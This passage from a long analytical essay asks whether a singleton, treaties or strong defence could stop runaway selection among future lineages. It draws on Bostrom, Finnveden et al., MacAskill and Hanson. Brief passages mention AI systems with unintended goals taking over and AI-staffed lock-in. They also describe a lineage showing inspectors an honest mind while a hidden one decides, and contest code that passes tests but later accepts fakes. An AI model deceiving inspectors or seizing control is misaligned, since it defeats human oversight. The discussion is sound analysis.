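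None of this proves that a singleton would fail. Flies didn't plan their suppressors, whereas people can study cancer and corruption and design institutions with both in mind. The models behind the "one patch" argument leave out foresight, as the paper states. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might also deliberately keep many different societies within it. Some could then fail without ruining the others, and the singleton could learn from those that did well. But it would judge them by its own standards, and competition among them would not show whether those standards were mistaken.

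## Whether a singleton would form and stay stable

A lineage with a small growth advantage may take more than ten thousand years to dominate the others. If a singleton formed within the next few centuries and lasted, such a small advantage would not have time to matter. In his 2005 note, Bostrom defines the "singleton hypothesis" as the claim that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he judges it more likely true than not.

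### The trend towards larger political units

Much of the case that a singleton would form rests on a historical trend towards larger-scale political organisation. Bostrom lists hunter-gatherer bands, chiefdoms, city-states, nation states, and today's regional alliances and international bodies, and says that extrapolating this trend points to a singleton. He cites Robert Wright's book *Nonzero*, which explains the trend by "non-zero-sum" interactions, in which both sides can gain. Better transport and communication let more people trade and work together, and societies that organise to collect these gains tend to absorb or outlast the others.

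The political scientist Alexander Wendt went further in a 2003 article, "Why a World State is Inevitable". He argued that as weapons become more destructive, states become less able to protect their people alone. He also argued that people want others to recognise them as equals with rights, and that this recognition is never secure while a stronger state can withdraw it by force. He expected the system of states to develop shared rules, then a world society, then collective security, and finally a world state. He thought every stage before the last was unstable, so setbacks could only delay the outcome, which he guessed would take one or two centuries.

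Even if he is right that the earlier stages are unstable, a world state might be unstable too, since states have civil wars. The wish for recognition can also break states up. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because colonies wanted their own governments.

Extrapolating from history doesn't give a clear date either. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world had about 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, and it has about 200 today. If the number kept falling at the same average percentage rate, it would reach one in about 2,000 years, but it has risen since 1945.

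Assadi observes that no state has ever ruled the whole world and no organism has ever included all other life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, a single authority over all humankind has arguably never existed, although people have proposed one since ancient times. This record is weaker evidence against a future singleton than it looks, because for most of history nobody had the technology to govern a whole planet.

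Assadi adds that a world government might not last long enough. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, so a government that lasted a million years before breaking up would cover a thousandth of that time. Selection among the successor states could then continue for far longer than it takes to have an effect. The government might still affect what came later if it had settled other star systems or changed its citizens' values before it fell.

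### Routes to unification

The world could unify voluntarily if national leaders gradually handed power to international bodies. Assadi notes that very different countries already have similar rules on human cloning. Assadi also notes that Hanson expects national elites to merge into a global one, which might come to act as a government. But international bodies mostly lack force. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are building weapons, but it has no army to stop them.

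Bostrom suggests that a catastrophe could increase support for unification, just as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But members of both kept their own armies, so even wars on that scale did not create a worldwide monopoly on force.

A new religion or ideology might succeed where existing institutions haven't. Assadi asks the reader to imagine someone in AD 600 wondering whether one state would ever control the Middle East and North Africa. That person would probably have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires and not foreseen the rise of Islam.

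Conquest could follow if one country's economy grew much faster than the rest. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. He suggests a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% today to, say, 95%. But Britain's output rose about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same relative gain would take a country from 15% to only about 76%. Reaching 95% would require a 108-fold gain.

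Rivals would also have time to respond. A country that grew ten percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world would need about 47 years to go from 15% to 95% of world output, and others could copy its methods or attack it before then. Conquest is therefore most plausible if the change is much faster, as it might be with an artificial intelligence that improves its own design and gets better at making further improvements. Assadi points out that even then, several countries might reach that stage at nearly the same time.

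Economic dominance may also be neither sufficient nor necessary for a singleton to form. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. If one nuclear power learned to block missiles and others did not, it might be able to conquer the world without growing richer. If every country could block them, the one with the strongest conventional forces might have the advantage.

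Bostrom suggests that surveillance, reliable lie detection and artificial intelligence might help a singleton form, while cryptography might make central control harder. He thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form, which is a reasonable guess, but the historical trend cannot establish it, and each route to unification could fail in an obvious way.

### Lock-in through artificial general intelligence

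A government also has to last, and governments so far have not lasted long compared with the periods at issue here. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change this. They define AGI as software that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

A feature of the future is said to be "locked in" once a wide range of possible outcomes has narrowed to a much smaller one. Society doesn't have to stop changing for this to happen. Human extinction would be one example, and another would be a wave of independent colonies spreading so far that nobody could ever coordinate them again.

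Their argument has four parts.

1. An institution could preserve complicated values. Written laws leave later readers to guess what the authors would have thought about new problems. A stored mind could answer questions about them. Error-correcting codes and copies in many places would protect it from anything short of a worldwide disaster or deliberate destruction.
2. It could find workers who carried out those values faithfully. Human officials have ambitions of their own, whereas designers might build AI systems that had none. A dominant institution could take its time over this, and it would need only systems of roughly human ability.
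3. It could prevent drift. AI systems must learn in order to act competently, and learning might change what they want. The institution could start up fresh copies of the original mind to judge hard cases, give each copy the evidence in a different order, and compare their answers. It could also have the original versions supervise more experienced ones.
4. It could prevent disruption. States have fallen to foreign intervention, changes of leader, new technology and rebellion. A worldwide institution has no foreigners to fear, software doesn't age, and loyal machines could outnumber any rebels.

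If some question kept producing disagreement among the copies, the institution could forbid anyone to investigate it. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophy and technological progress. Finnveden and his co-authors are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could remain stable there for that long even if it stagnated completely. They think it is more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years if no aliens interfere. They are less certain of their claims about faithful workers and drift than of the rest.

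These claims are only about what people could do with AGI. Nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI system exactly the goals its designers intend. If nobody solves this problem, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems with unintended goals to take over.

The argument also assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself, so it supports the claim that a singleton would form much less than the claim that one could last. If a hundred rival powers used the same methods to fix a hundred different sets of values, each lineage would pass on its values accurately, which makes selection more effective. The paper's answer, which is close to Shulman's earlier one about patient lineages, is that no set of values has much of an advantage if AI systems can pursue money and power equally well whatever their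 final goals.

They do give one reason to expect stability eventually. If society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it never leaves, it will almost certainly enter one in the end. But a singleton isn't the only such state. Suppose that a permanent singleton forms with a constant chance a per year, and that independent colonies spread beyond control with a constant chance b. If both chances are small, then

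P(singleton comes first) ≈ a/(a + b)

If a is 0.1% and b is 0.3%, the singleton comes first only a quarter of the time, however long one waits.

### From a decade in power to a million years

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, argues that lock-in may begin soon. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), from his *Better Futures* series, he estimates that about a third of the expected variance in the future's value will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

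MacAskill imagines a dominant power that trains an AGI to understand and enforce its constitution, then puts the AGI in charge of every military and police robot. If anyone later doubted whether the system was still loyal, they could reload the original version and ask it. He compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton.

The power would not need the full technology at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to become secure for another twenty, and then for forty. Finnveden and his co-authors make a similar point and add that people might agree to a little stability before deciding which values to preserve.

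Whether this works depends on how fast the risk of failure falls. Suppose leaders have a 5% chance of losing control in the first decade and that each later period is twice as long as the one before. If the chance of failure halves with each period, they have about a 90% chance of keeping control forever. If it stays at 5% per period, they have about a 42% chance of lasting a little over a million years. And if it stays at 5% per decade, they will probably lose control within 140 years.

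Past states show little sign of such a fall in risk. In 2023 Marten Scheffer and colleagues analysed how long hundreds of premodern states lasted. They found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then levelled off. MacAskill would reply that those states had mortal rulers, human soldiers and foreign enemies. That reply is fair, but the forecast then depends almost entirely on technology that nobody has tested in a government.

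MacAskill thinks people will try, because rulers have usually wanted to keep power and suppress rival beliefs. AGI could give them further reasons. Technology might change so fast that leaders would need strong controls just to survive the next few years. And if medicine let them live indefinitely, self-interest would make them care about the distant future.

### Rot and cultural drift

Hanson doubts that an institution without rivals would keep working. In his 2021 Overcoming Bias post *Will World Government Rot?*, he observes that some kinds of systems innovate and grow while others decay and die, and warns that global governance might make the whole world system decay faster.

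Hanson's standard example of decay is software. Programmers adapt a working program to one new need after another, and its parts come to depend on each other in complicated ways. Eventually almost any useful change breaks something else, and writing a new program becomes easier than changing the old one. He thinks legal systems and companies decay in much the same way. An economy can keep improving even if every company is decaying, because new companies replace old ones, but nothing outside a world government could replace it.

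The resets that Finnveden et al. describe are a partial answer. An institution that could restart from a clean copy would not have to keep every hasty repair it had made. However, the copy would suit the world as it was when someone saved it. If the world had changed a great deal since then, the copy would need the same adaptations again. An institution could avoid this by stopping the world from changing, but Hanson would probably count that as a form of decay.

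In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson writes that a world government could preserve itself more easily than other governments, even if it did harm, because it would face no outside threats. It might also promise more than it could deliver. If the government were bad, rot might at least bring it down.

He later came to worry more about a world government that did not rot. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he considers one that adopts "futarchy", his proposal that voters choose the goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. Such a government might prevent a collapse of civilisation if its goals ruled one out. But he concedes that he had missed the most worrying possibility, a competent world government with bad values.

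Hanson discusses where those values might come from in his work on cultural drift. He argues that, until a few centuries ago, the world had a great many small peasant cultures, and that famine, disease and war regularly destroyed those whose customs worked badly. Since then, most have merged into a few large cultures whose elites share many values. Selection is now weaker because disasters destroy fewer cultures, yet it has more to correct because conditions change faster and activists deliberately change norms. Hanson sees falling birth rates as the clearest sign that rich societies are drifting towards customs that cannot sustain them.

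This process requires only a widely shared culture, not a world government. It also may not last. Hanson expects insular groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, to replace the societies around them if present trends continue, and selection would then resume. A world government could prevent that by making such groups conform, but if its own culture were failing, this would remove the most likely successors.

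In an idealised case where each of ten cultures has an independent 50% chance of ruining itself over some period, the chance that all ten do so is about one in a thousand. If the world relied on a single culture, the chance of ruin would be one in two. Real cultures copy each other, so the true difference is smaller.

### Governing across light-years

Even a competent singleton might lose control of its settlers. In a 2018 essay for Nautilus, the philosopher Émile Torres (then writing as Phil Torres) argues that colonies would grow apart in their biology, technology, languages and beliefs until they could hardly understand one another. They would then face a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive preparations look to the other like plans for an attack.

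People on Earth can escape this dilemma by creating a state that protects them from each other. Torres doubts that this would work in space, because police would arrive decades too late. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light, for example, would take about 82 years to reach the planet Gliese 581 d, which is 20.4 light-years away, and news of its arrival would take another 20 years to return. Torres also expects deterrence to fail, since victims might not know which of many civilisations had attacked them, and a surprise attack might leave them unable to retaliate.

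The essay draws on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who argues in his book *Dark Skies* that independent colonies in our own solar system would become dangerous rivals. One reason is that anyone who could deflect an asteroid away from a planet could also steer one towards it.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković replies in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that only communication delays of thousands or millions of years would have some of the effects that Torres predicts. Messages take minutes or hours within the solar system and years or decades between neighbouring stars. He considers the delays between neighbouring stars comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer.

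A government can tolerate longer delays when things change slowly. Suppose a colony rebels and the nearest loyal forces are ten light-years away. The news takes ten years to reach them, and their ships, travelling at half the speed of light, take another twenty to arrive. By then, a rebel economy growing by 1% a year would be about 35% larger, and one growing by 5% a year would be about 4.3 times as large. If it doubled every month, as Hanson estimated for an economy of uploads, the rebels would have used every resource in their system long before the ships came. A mature, slow-growing civilisation could therefore govern a much larger region than a young, fast-growing one.

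Ćirković also denies that conflict is likely. He argues that aggression and the urge to expand come from natural selection, and that beings that design themselves would leave these motives behind. Yet he says that a machine devoted to building spaceships would easily beat one devoted to making paperclips and would fill the universe with its own values. This would be selection among designed beings, which can also favour aggression where aggression gives an advantage.

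In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom suggests how a singleton could govern its colonies without relying on rapid orders from home. Before allowing colonisation, it could design the colonists to want to obey some basic laws and to make sure their descendants did too.

This would have to work extremely reliably. If settlers founded colonies in 100 billion star systems and one founding in a billion lost the commitment, about a hundred colonies would be lawless. That might be tolerable if their neighbours were loyal and strong enough to contain them. Finnveden and colleagues see a further difficulty in keeping interpretations of the law consistent. A central authority can give everybody the same interpretation, but a colony across the galaxy could wait up to 200,000 years for an answer. Local judges would be much quicker, but their interpretations might slowly diverge until loyal colonies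 fought each other over what the law meant.

### When civilisations meet

A singleton that keeps all its settlers loyal may still meet a civilisation from elsewhere. Under Bostrom's definition, many singletons can exist in the universe as long as they are too far apart to affect one another. When two come within reach of each other, neither is a singleton any longer. Assadi, crediting Finnveden, points out that the problem of competition then starts again, and that this could happen at every such meeting.

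In 2021 Hanson and three co-authors estimated that our descendants might meet another expanding civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The estimate depends on a speculative model in which such civilisations are common enough to explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think aliens are the most likely thing to upset an otherwise permanent order, because they might already be stronger at first contact.

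A civilisation that delayed its expansion for a long time would lose little territory. Suppose two civilisations a billion light-years apart would otherwise start at the same time and expand at 0.8c. If one waits a million years, their meeting point shifts by 400,000 light-years, less than a thousandth of the distance each has covered. It would lose more by expanding 10% more slowly than its neighbour, since it would then get only about 47% of the way across before they met, instead of halfway.

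So a singleton could probably protect eudaemonic life at home and still hold a large territory at first contact, as long as it expanded quickly. After that it would have to keep up with the other civilisation. But chance often outweighs small advantages when selection acts on so few competitors. The two civilisations might also have no reason to compete. Bostrom suggests that all sufficiently advanced cultures may come to share the same basic values, and he would count everyone who held those values as one singleton.

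### The danger of permanent tyranny

The features that would let a singleton protect good values for a very long time would also let it protect bad ones. Bostrom notes that when a state goes wrong today, others may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants, or provide a model for reformers. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. The law professor Ilya Somin emphasises emigration in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, since people harmed by a world government could not escape by moving abroad.

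Caplan has developed the argument furthest. In a 2005 post on Econlib, he says totalitarian regimes last only if they manage succession well, because a new leader may not believe in the system. A regime could protect future leaders from doubt by isolating them, but a country that isolates itself falls behind its rivals. Regimes therefore have to expose future leaders to the outside world, where they can see that other people live better.

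A worldwide regime would escape this dilemma. It would have no successful neighbours to admire and no rivals to keep up with, so stagnation would not threaten it. In a passage that Assadi quotes from a later chapter, Caplan adds that stagnation could make the regime safer, because officials can follow a rule against all change more easily than they can work out which changes are dangerous. In that chapter he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand.

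Technology could solve the succession problem more directly. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who uploads his mind and staffs the party leadership, the police and the army with copies of himself. He adds that a future dictator might not need to watch the population, because the regime could design new citizens who sincerely supported it. He also expects those who seize such power to be unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, so their rule could be much worse than an average person's.

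It isn't clear how much a dictator would gain from not ageing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than ageing, but a worldwide regime with loyal machines would also be protected from most of those.

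One possible safeguard is to lock in fewer things. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It might permanently forbid tyranny and leave almost everything else open. But it would need much of the same surveillance and military power as a tyranny, and anyone who captured the institution would control both.

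Assadi doubts that people can do much to prevent value erosion. He measures its tractability as the probability that it happens if nobody tries to prevent it, minus the probability that it happens despite the best reasonable effort. He suspects the difference is small. Anyone who accepts that competition, rather than deliberate choice, has shaped most of history should also doubt that their own choices will redirect it.

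That inference is weaker if MacAskill is right that AGI will soon give a few people much more control over the future than anyone has had before. But that control would also let them do more damage. If a campaign for world government reduced the chance of value erosion from 40% to 39% and raised the chance of permanent tyranny by two percentage points, it would do more harm than good unless value erosion was at least twice as bad as tyranny.

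## Agreements, property rights and strong defence as alternatives

A world government might become a permanent tyranny, so a milder way of stopping selection would be attractive. Assadi's two alternatives are strong multilateral coordination and a strong defensive advantage. Both are possible counterexamples to Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could stop selection. With strong coordination, independent powers would jointly give up practices that help each of them compete but that none of them wants.

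### Coordination without a ruler

In a 1968 essay, the ecologist Garrett Hardin assumed that people who share a resource will ruin it unless a state manages it or divides it into private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of people sharing resources successfully without either. Assadi retells one from Alanya, a town on the Turkish coast. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences and divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots, far enough apart that the boats didn't interfere with each other. They drew lots for their starting spots and moved along by one every day, so everybody got a turn at the best places. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves. Farmers in Switzerland and Japan have managed common land under other arrangements for centuries.

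The rule in Alanya was easy to enforce, because anyone who took the wrong spot would meet the person whose turn it was. The fishers also lived in a country with police, which limited how violent their disputes could become. And nobody could gain so much from one day's cheating that the others couldn't stop him the next day.

Competing lineages might not have that last protection. Suppose cheating brings a one-time gain G, after which the others stop cooperating and the cheat loses L every year. If it values each year's income at δ times the previous year's, it does better to stay honest when

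δL/(1 − δ) ≥ G

With δ = 0.95, the threat of losing one unit a year outweighs a one-time gain of up to 19 units. Patient parties should therefore keep many agreements, but only if the victim of a breach can still retaliate. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Patience doesn't help them, because whoever is shot can't retaliate.

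A lineage could also escape retaliation by outgrowing its victims. If it secretly grew one percentage point a year faster than a treaty allowed, it would be only about 10% larger than an honest rival after ten years, so its rivals would have time to respond. But an upload population that doubled every week would grow a thousandfold in ten weeks, leaving them much less time.

Assadi's worldwide example is the campaign against CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase them out in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every UN member has since joined. The treaty has no police force, but its members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for substitutes. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers used air measurements to trace much of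 the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell again.

The protocol required fairly little of its members, because companies could make substitutes and no country's military or economic rank depended on its refrigerators. A treaty to protect eudaemonic life would require powers to give up the things that help them outgrow one another.

### Why rational rivals may still fight

Wars destroy some of what the two sides are fighting over, so Fearon asks why rational leaders don't simply agree on the likely result and save the cost. Suppose two states can either divide $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both should prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, let p be A's chance of winning, and let c_A and c_B be the costs of war to each side as shares of the prize. Both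 sides prefer peace if A's share x satisfies

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

This result assumes that the leaders don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize. Fearon thinks they can usually divide it, since they can add money to the deal or draw lots. He finds two other, more important reasons why they might miss a deal that both would prefer.

One obstacle to agreement is that leaders have private information about their own strength and determination, and can get better terms by exaggerating. If both sides feel certain of winning a $100 prize, each expects to make $80 after the costs of fighting, so no division of the $100 can satisfy them both. Telling the truth may not help. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders were willing to compromise, and they understood the balance of forces much better than Russia's leaders did. But the Russians had no reason to believe boasts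 about the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

The other reason is that a state may be unable to commit to a deal. Assadi imagines two countries that agree the stronger one would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources 60 to 40. But once the stronger country controlled its 60%, it would be even stronger and could demand more. The weaker country might therefore prefer to fight while it still had a 40% chance of winning.

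A eudaemonic lineage with a faster-growing rival would face this problem in a severe form. Suppose it has a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 30% chance from next year on. A war would use up one year's worth of the disputed resources, and the lineage values each year at 90% of the year before. All years together, including this one, are then worth ten times this year alone, so attacking now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If the lineage waits, its rival will offer only enough from next year on to prevent a war, which is 20% of the resources each year. Even if the rival gave up all the resources this year, peace would be worth only 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. Both sides would prefer a permanent division of 70 to 30, but the rival cannot guarantee that it would honour one.

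*The Causes of War*, a set of university lecture notes, lists the costs of peace as a further obstacle. Two powers that must stay armed forever to deter each other might spend less by fighting once and then disarming. For lineages that expect to last millions of years, the cost of staying armed could be very large.

### Ways to make promises binding

Several inventions might make commitments easier. Assadi reports a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining a climate treaty should deposit large sums and lose them if they break the rules. Peace treaties could use the same method. Cryptographic services can already hold such deposits without a bank, though their typical users at present are criminals.

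A deposit deters cheating best when cheating brings a one-time gain. If a lineage forfeited 90% of its wealth but then grew 0.1 percentage points a year faster than everybody else, it would regain its relative position in about 2,300 years (ln 10/0.001). A patient lineage might accept that. The other parties to the agreement would have to take away the growth advantage as well as the deposit, which requires some ability to use force.

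That force might come from what Bostrom and Shulman call "treaty bots", machines that rivals build together to enforce an agreement. Both sides would inspect the design, and neither could call the machines off afterwards. But each side would have to be sure that the other had not hidden something in the machines.

The Underhanded C Contest, in which entrants write C programs that look harmless to expert readers but do something malicious, gives a reason to doubt that agreements could be verified by inspecting software. In 2015 the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a disarmament organisation, on a scenario in which two states had agreed to dismantle warheads under inspection. To protect military secrets, a program would compare measurements of each object with those of a trusted one and report only "yes" or "no". Entrants had to write a program that behaved correctly in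 tests but later accepted fakes, so that a state could get credit for destroying weapons it had kept. The winning program changed the number of bytes it analysed, which let an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead.

The organisers wanted the cleverest trick, so we can't infer from the contest how often such tricks would succeed in practice. Assadi credits Lennart Heim with the point that the winning trick might have failed in a language that lets people prove mathematically what a program does. Even then, the two sides could misunderstand what the proof covered. A treaty bot would also need to be far more complicated than a program that answers yes or no, leaving more places to hide a flaw.

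Cryptography might help with private information too. In a "zero-knowledge proof", one party proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A state might someday use one to keep its submarines' locations secret while showing that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. But the proof would be only as trustworthy as the sensors that supplied the data.

Some writers expect artificial general intelligences to avoid most of these difficulties by showing one another their code and rewriting themselves so that they can't break their promises. Assadi isn't convinced. If such systems resemble larger versions of today's neural networks, their code may be about as hard to read as a brain, although they might redesign themselves to be more transparent. A lineage could also show inspectors an honest mind while a hidden one made the decisions, so the inspectors would have to search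 its territory too.

Technology may improve deception as much as inspection. I agree with Assadi that nobody should be very confident about which will have the advantage, and a treaty meant to last for millions of years needs inspection to have it nearly all the time.

### Agreement through shared values

Powers that want the same things have less to fight about. Assadi considers whether wealth might also reduce conflict. He quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argues that prosperity gives a victor more to take but also makes people more content with what they have, and that the second effect is stronger.

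Suppose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, and two equally rich powers could fight a war in which the winner takes everything above the loser's subsistence. If each had ten times subsistence wealth, a power would need a 77% chance of winning to prefer war. At a thousand times subsistence, it would need 91%. But a power that wanted as many monuments as possible would fight at roughly even odds however rich it was. Since selection in a growing economy favours desires that are hard to satisfy, wealth might reduce the willingness to fight mainly in lineages that were already losing ground.

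Moral views might also converge. People's disagreements may turn out to be about facts, which research can settle. There may be objective moral truths that any careful investigator would find. Or, if there are none, everyone might still arrive at the same values after thinking their own through. Assadi presents these as possibilities without endorsing any.

Sharing a moral theory wouldn't always prevent conflict. Two egoists who both believe that everyone should pursue their own interests will still compete for the same star. Convergence helps only if people come to want the same outcome. It would also have to happen before the least reflective lineages had taken most of the resources.

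### A war that ends in a permanent alliance

Eudaemonic agents might survive even if agreements fail and a general war for resources breaks out. Bostrom points out that intelligent agents, unlike plants and most animals, can form strategic alliances, so a war need not set all the eudaemonic agents against all the others. With mind-scanning and technology for controlling motivation, agents might commit themselves to an alliance forever. Rival coalitions would bargain for the support of uncommitted agents, and some eudaemonic agents might get good terms from the coalition that eventually won. Those terms would protect them permanently, since nobody could change sides afterwards.

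The terms eudaemonic agents could get would depend on how much the coalitions needed their help. Suppose two coalitions each have 45% of the military power and eudaemonic agents have the remaining 10%. Either coalition could win with their help, so they might get far more than a tenth of the gains. If the coalitions had 60% and 30% instead, the larger could win alone and would have little reason to offer eudaemonic agents anything. Eudaemonic agents would do best to bargain early, before their slow growth made their support worthless.

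Bostrom calls this route a "detour" that would waste lives, weapons and chances to cooperate, and might kill everyone. He would rather form a singleton directly, because he thinks the victorious alliance would already be one. The alliance would enforce basic laws on its members and have no outside rivals. To stay stable, it would also have to control selection among its members.

### Is the claim true by definition?

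If a victorious alliance counts as a singleton, many proposed alternatives to one may count as well. Bostrom already counts self-enforcing moral codes and universally shared values as singletons, because they too could solve global coordination problems. According to the EA Forum's entry on singletons, humanity would be one if it behaved "roughly like a coherent agent".

In the broadest sense, a singleton is whatever solves global coordination problems. The claim that only a singleton could solve runaway competition is then true by definition. A successful treaty would not refute Bostrom, because he could call the treaty a singleton.

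His definition does have some content, though, since it also requires control over matters such as taxation and territory. The Montreal Protocol has no such control, yet it dealt with a global coordination problem. Bostrom's thesis would therefore be false if an agreement that narrow could protect eudaemonic life. A version that exposes this risk more clearly would be:

*As long as several powers can each leave an agreement and defend themselves, no agreement that restricts only particular practices will keep the resources of eudaemonic agents from shrinking far below what they would otherwise have had.*

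A treaty against unlimited copying of uploads could refute this claim if the treaty lasted for many generations, its members stayed free to leave, and other agents did not displace eudaemonic ones.

The claim has some historical support. In 1922 the leading naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, and then competed by building cruisers. When a treaty restricts one form of competition, powers can usually find another. To stop selection altogether, a treaty would have to cover almost everything that affected its members' growth, including taxation and territory. Such a treaty would probably meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

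But people might not need to stop selection altogether. If only a few practices, such as removing consciousness from workers, gave a decisive advantage by sacrificing eudaemonic life, banning those few might be enough. The narrower claim is therefore probably true if there are many separate practices of this kind and probably false if there are only a few, but nobody knows which is the case.

The wording also matters in practice, because someone who hears that only a singleton will work may campaign for a world state when a treaty or a moral code would satisfy the same argument. The dangers differ, because a tyrant can capture a world army more easily than a moral code, although neighbours who enforce a code by punishing every dissenter can be oppressive too. Assadi suggests that promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising than promoting world government.

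### Strong defence

A world of secure, independent powers would avoid the dispute about definitions, since it would have no highest decision-maker of any kind. Assadi offers a possible precedent in the Andamanese, hunter-gatherers who live on islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced other hunter-gatherers but couldn't reach the remotest islands until ships improved, so distance served as a defence for the Andamanese.

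The islanders had no control over when distance stopped protecting them. After the British founded a settlement on the islands in 1858, disease and violence killed most of the people on the main islands. Some islanders still live by hunting and gathering, but distance alone no longer protects the most isolated group. It also depends on a higher authority, India, which forbids outsiders to approach its island.

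Distances between stars might give defenders a much more lasting advantage. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković argues that an interstellar invasion would be extremely difficult logistically. Defenders could see more, supply themselves more easily and concentrate their forces. If they were losing, they could destroy everything in the system except the star, leaving little to plunder. An attacker who wanted more energy would do better to take one of the galaxy's billions of undefended stars. He makes an exception for attackers with far better technology, who he thinks could include aliens but probably not other descendants of humanity.

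His argument works best against conquest for profit, but destroying a rival may be much easier than robbing one. A one-tonne object travelling at 90% of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 28,000 megatons of TNT. If it were launched from ten light-years away, the light from the launch would reach the target only about 13 months before the object did. People spread across many habitats could survive such an attack, but those on a single planet might not. Ćirković also expects anyone who wants to spread an ideology to send messages or self-copying software rather than soldiers, which might change what a lineage values without a battle.

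Where defence is stronger than attack, agreements are also easier to reach. In Fearon's model, p_f is A's chance of winning if A attacks first, p_s is A's chance if B attacks first, and c_A and c_B are what each side would lose by fighting, as shares of the prize. Neither side gains by attacking when A's share lies between p_f − c_A and p_s + c_B. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched and each would lose a tenth of the prize by fighting. If whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time, A will attack if it has less than 55% and B will attack if A has more than 45%, so no division is stable. If the defender wins 65% of the time, any division that gives A between 25% and 75% is stable.

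Cosmic expansion may eventually provide a perfect defence. Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years it will cut groups of galaxies off from one another completely. But lineages within the same group could still reach each other. The race to settle the universe would also have ended long before, so the isolation would mostly protect whoever had won it.

### Why secure borders don't win unclaimed stars

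A lineage whose home is safe from any attack can keep what it has, but its defences don't help it gain more. If it stays in one system while its rivals settle the other hundred billion in its galaxy, its share of the galaxy becomes negligible even if nobody attacks it. A lineage that cares about its share must still compete to settle new systems, and Assadi observes that strong defence may help only people who are willing to give up present consumption for benefits far in the future.

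In theory, property rights could solve the problem. The powers might allot the stars before anyone had reached them, much as the fishers of Alanya drew lots for fishing spots. Each lineage could then travel at its own pace without losing its share.

But strong defence would make such a settlement harder to enforce. Whoever seized a star that belonged to someone else would become its defender. If attacking takes ten times the resources of defending, the rightful owner would need ten times the squatter's resources to get the star back. Other lineages could refuse to trade with the squatter, but a star system may supply everything the squatter needs. A strong defensive advantage therefore helps powers agree about territory they already hold, but it gives them a reason to cheat over territory that nobody holds yet.

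Secure borders also don't stop selection within them, for example among a lineage's own uploads. Each power would have to tax or restrain its own fitness-maximisers, as Bostrom wants a singleton to do for the whole world. It could at least do this without becoming vulnerable to its neighbours, and if one power's government failed, the others might survive.

### A lower bound on the probability

Assadi combines his three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

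P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defence | neither of the others)

The vertical bar means "given that". He doesn't propose any numbers, so suppose the three probabilities are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Their product is 0.21. If there is also a 20% chance that humanity dies out or loses control to artificial intelligence first, the result falls to about 0.17.

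A very low bound requires a lot of confidence. If all three probabilities are equal, each must be below about 0.22 for the product to be under 1%. That means being at least 78% sure of strong coordination even without a world government, and at least 78% sure of strong defence even without the other two. Being almost certain of just one condition would also work. The conditions have to last as well, so a treaty that collapsed after a thousand years might not count.

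The conditions may also depend on one another. If deception made a world government impossible, treaties would probably fail too, and the second probability should be higher than 0.6. If a world government was impossible because no power could conquer any other, strong defence would be more likely, and the third probability should be lower than 0.5.

The bound also assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions are absent. Patient planning is one reason to doubt this. Assadi discusses it as a way of using a defensive advantage, but Shulman's patient lineages would keep their final values throughout the race even if defence became strong only at the end. If such lineages divided the universe among themselves, the result might resemble a bargain they would have accepted at the start, in which case it would not be evolutionary by Assadi's test. Another reason for doubt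 is that competition might happen to favour what people would have chosen anyway.

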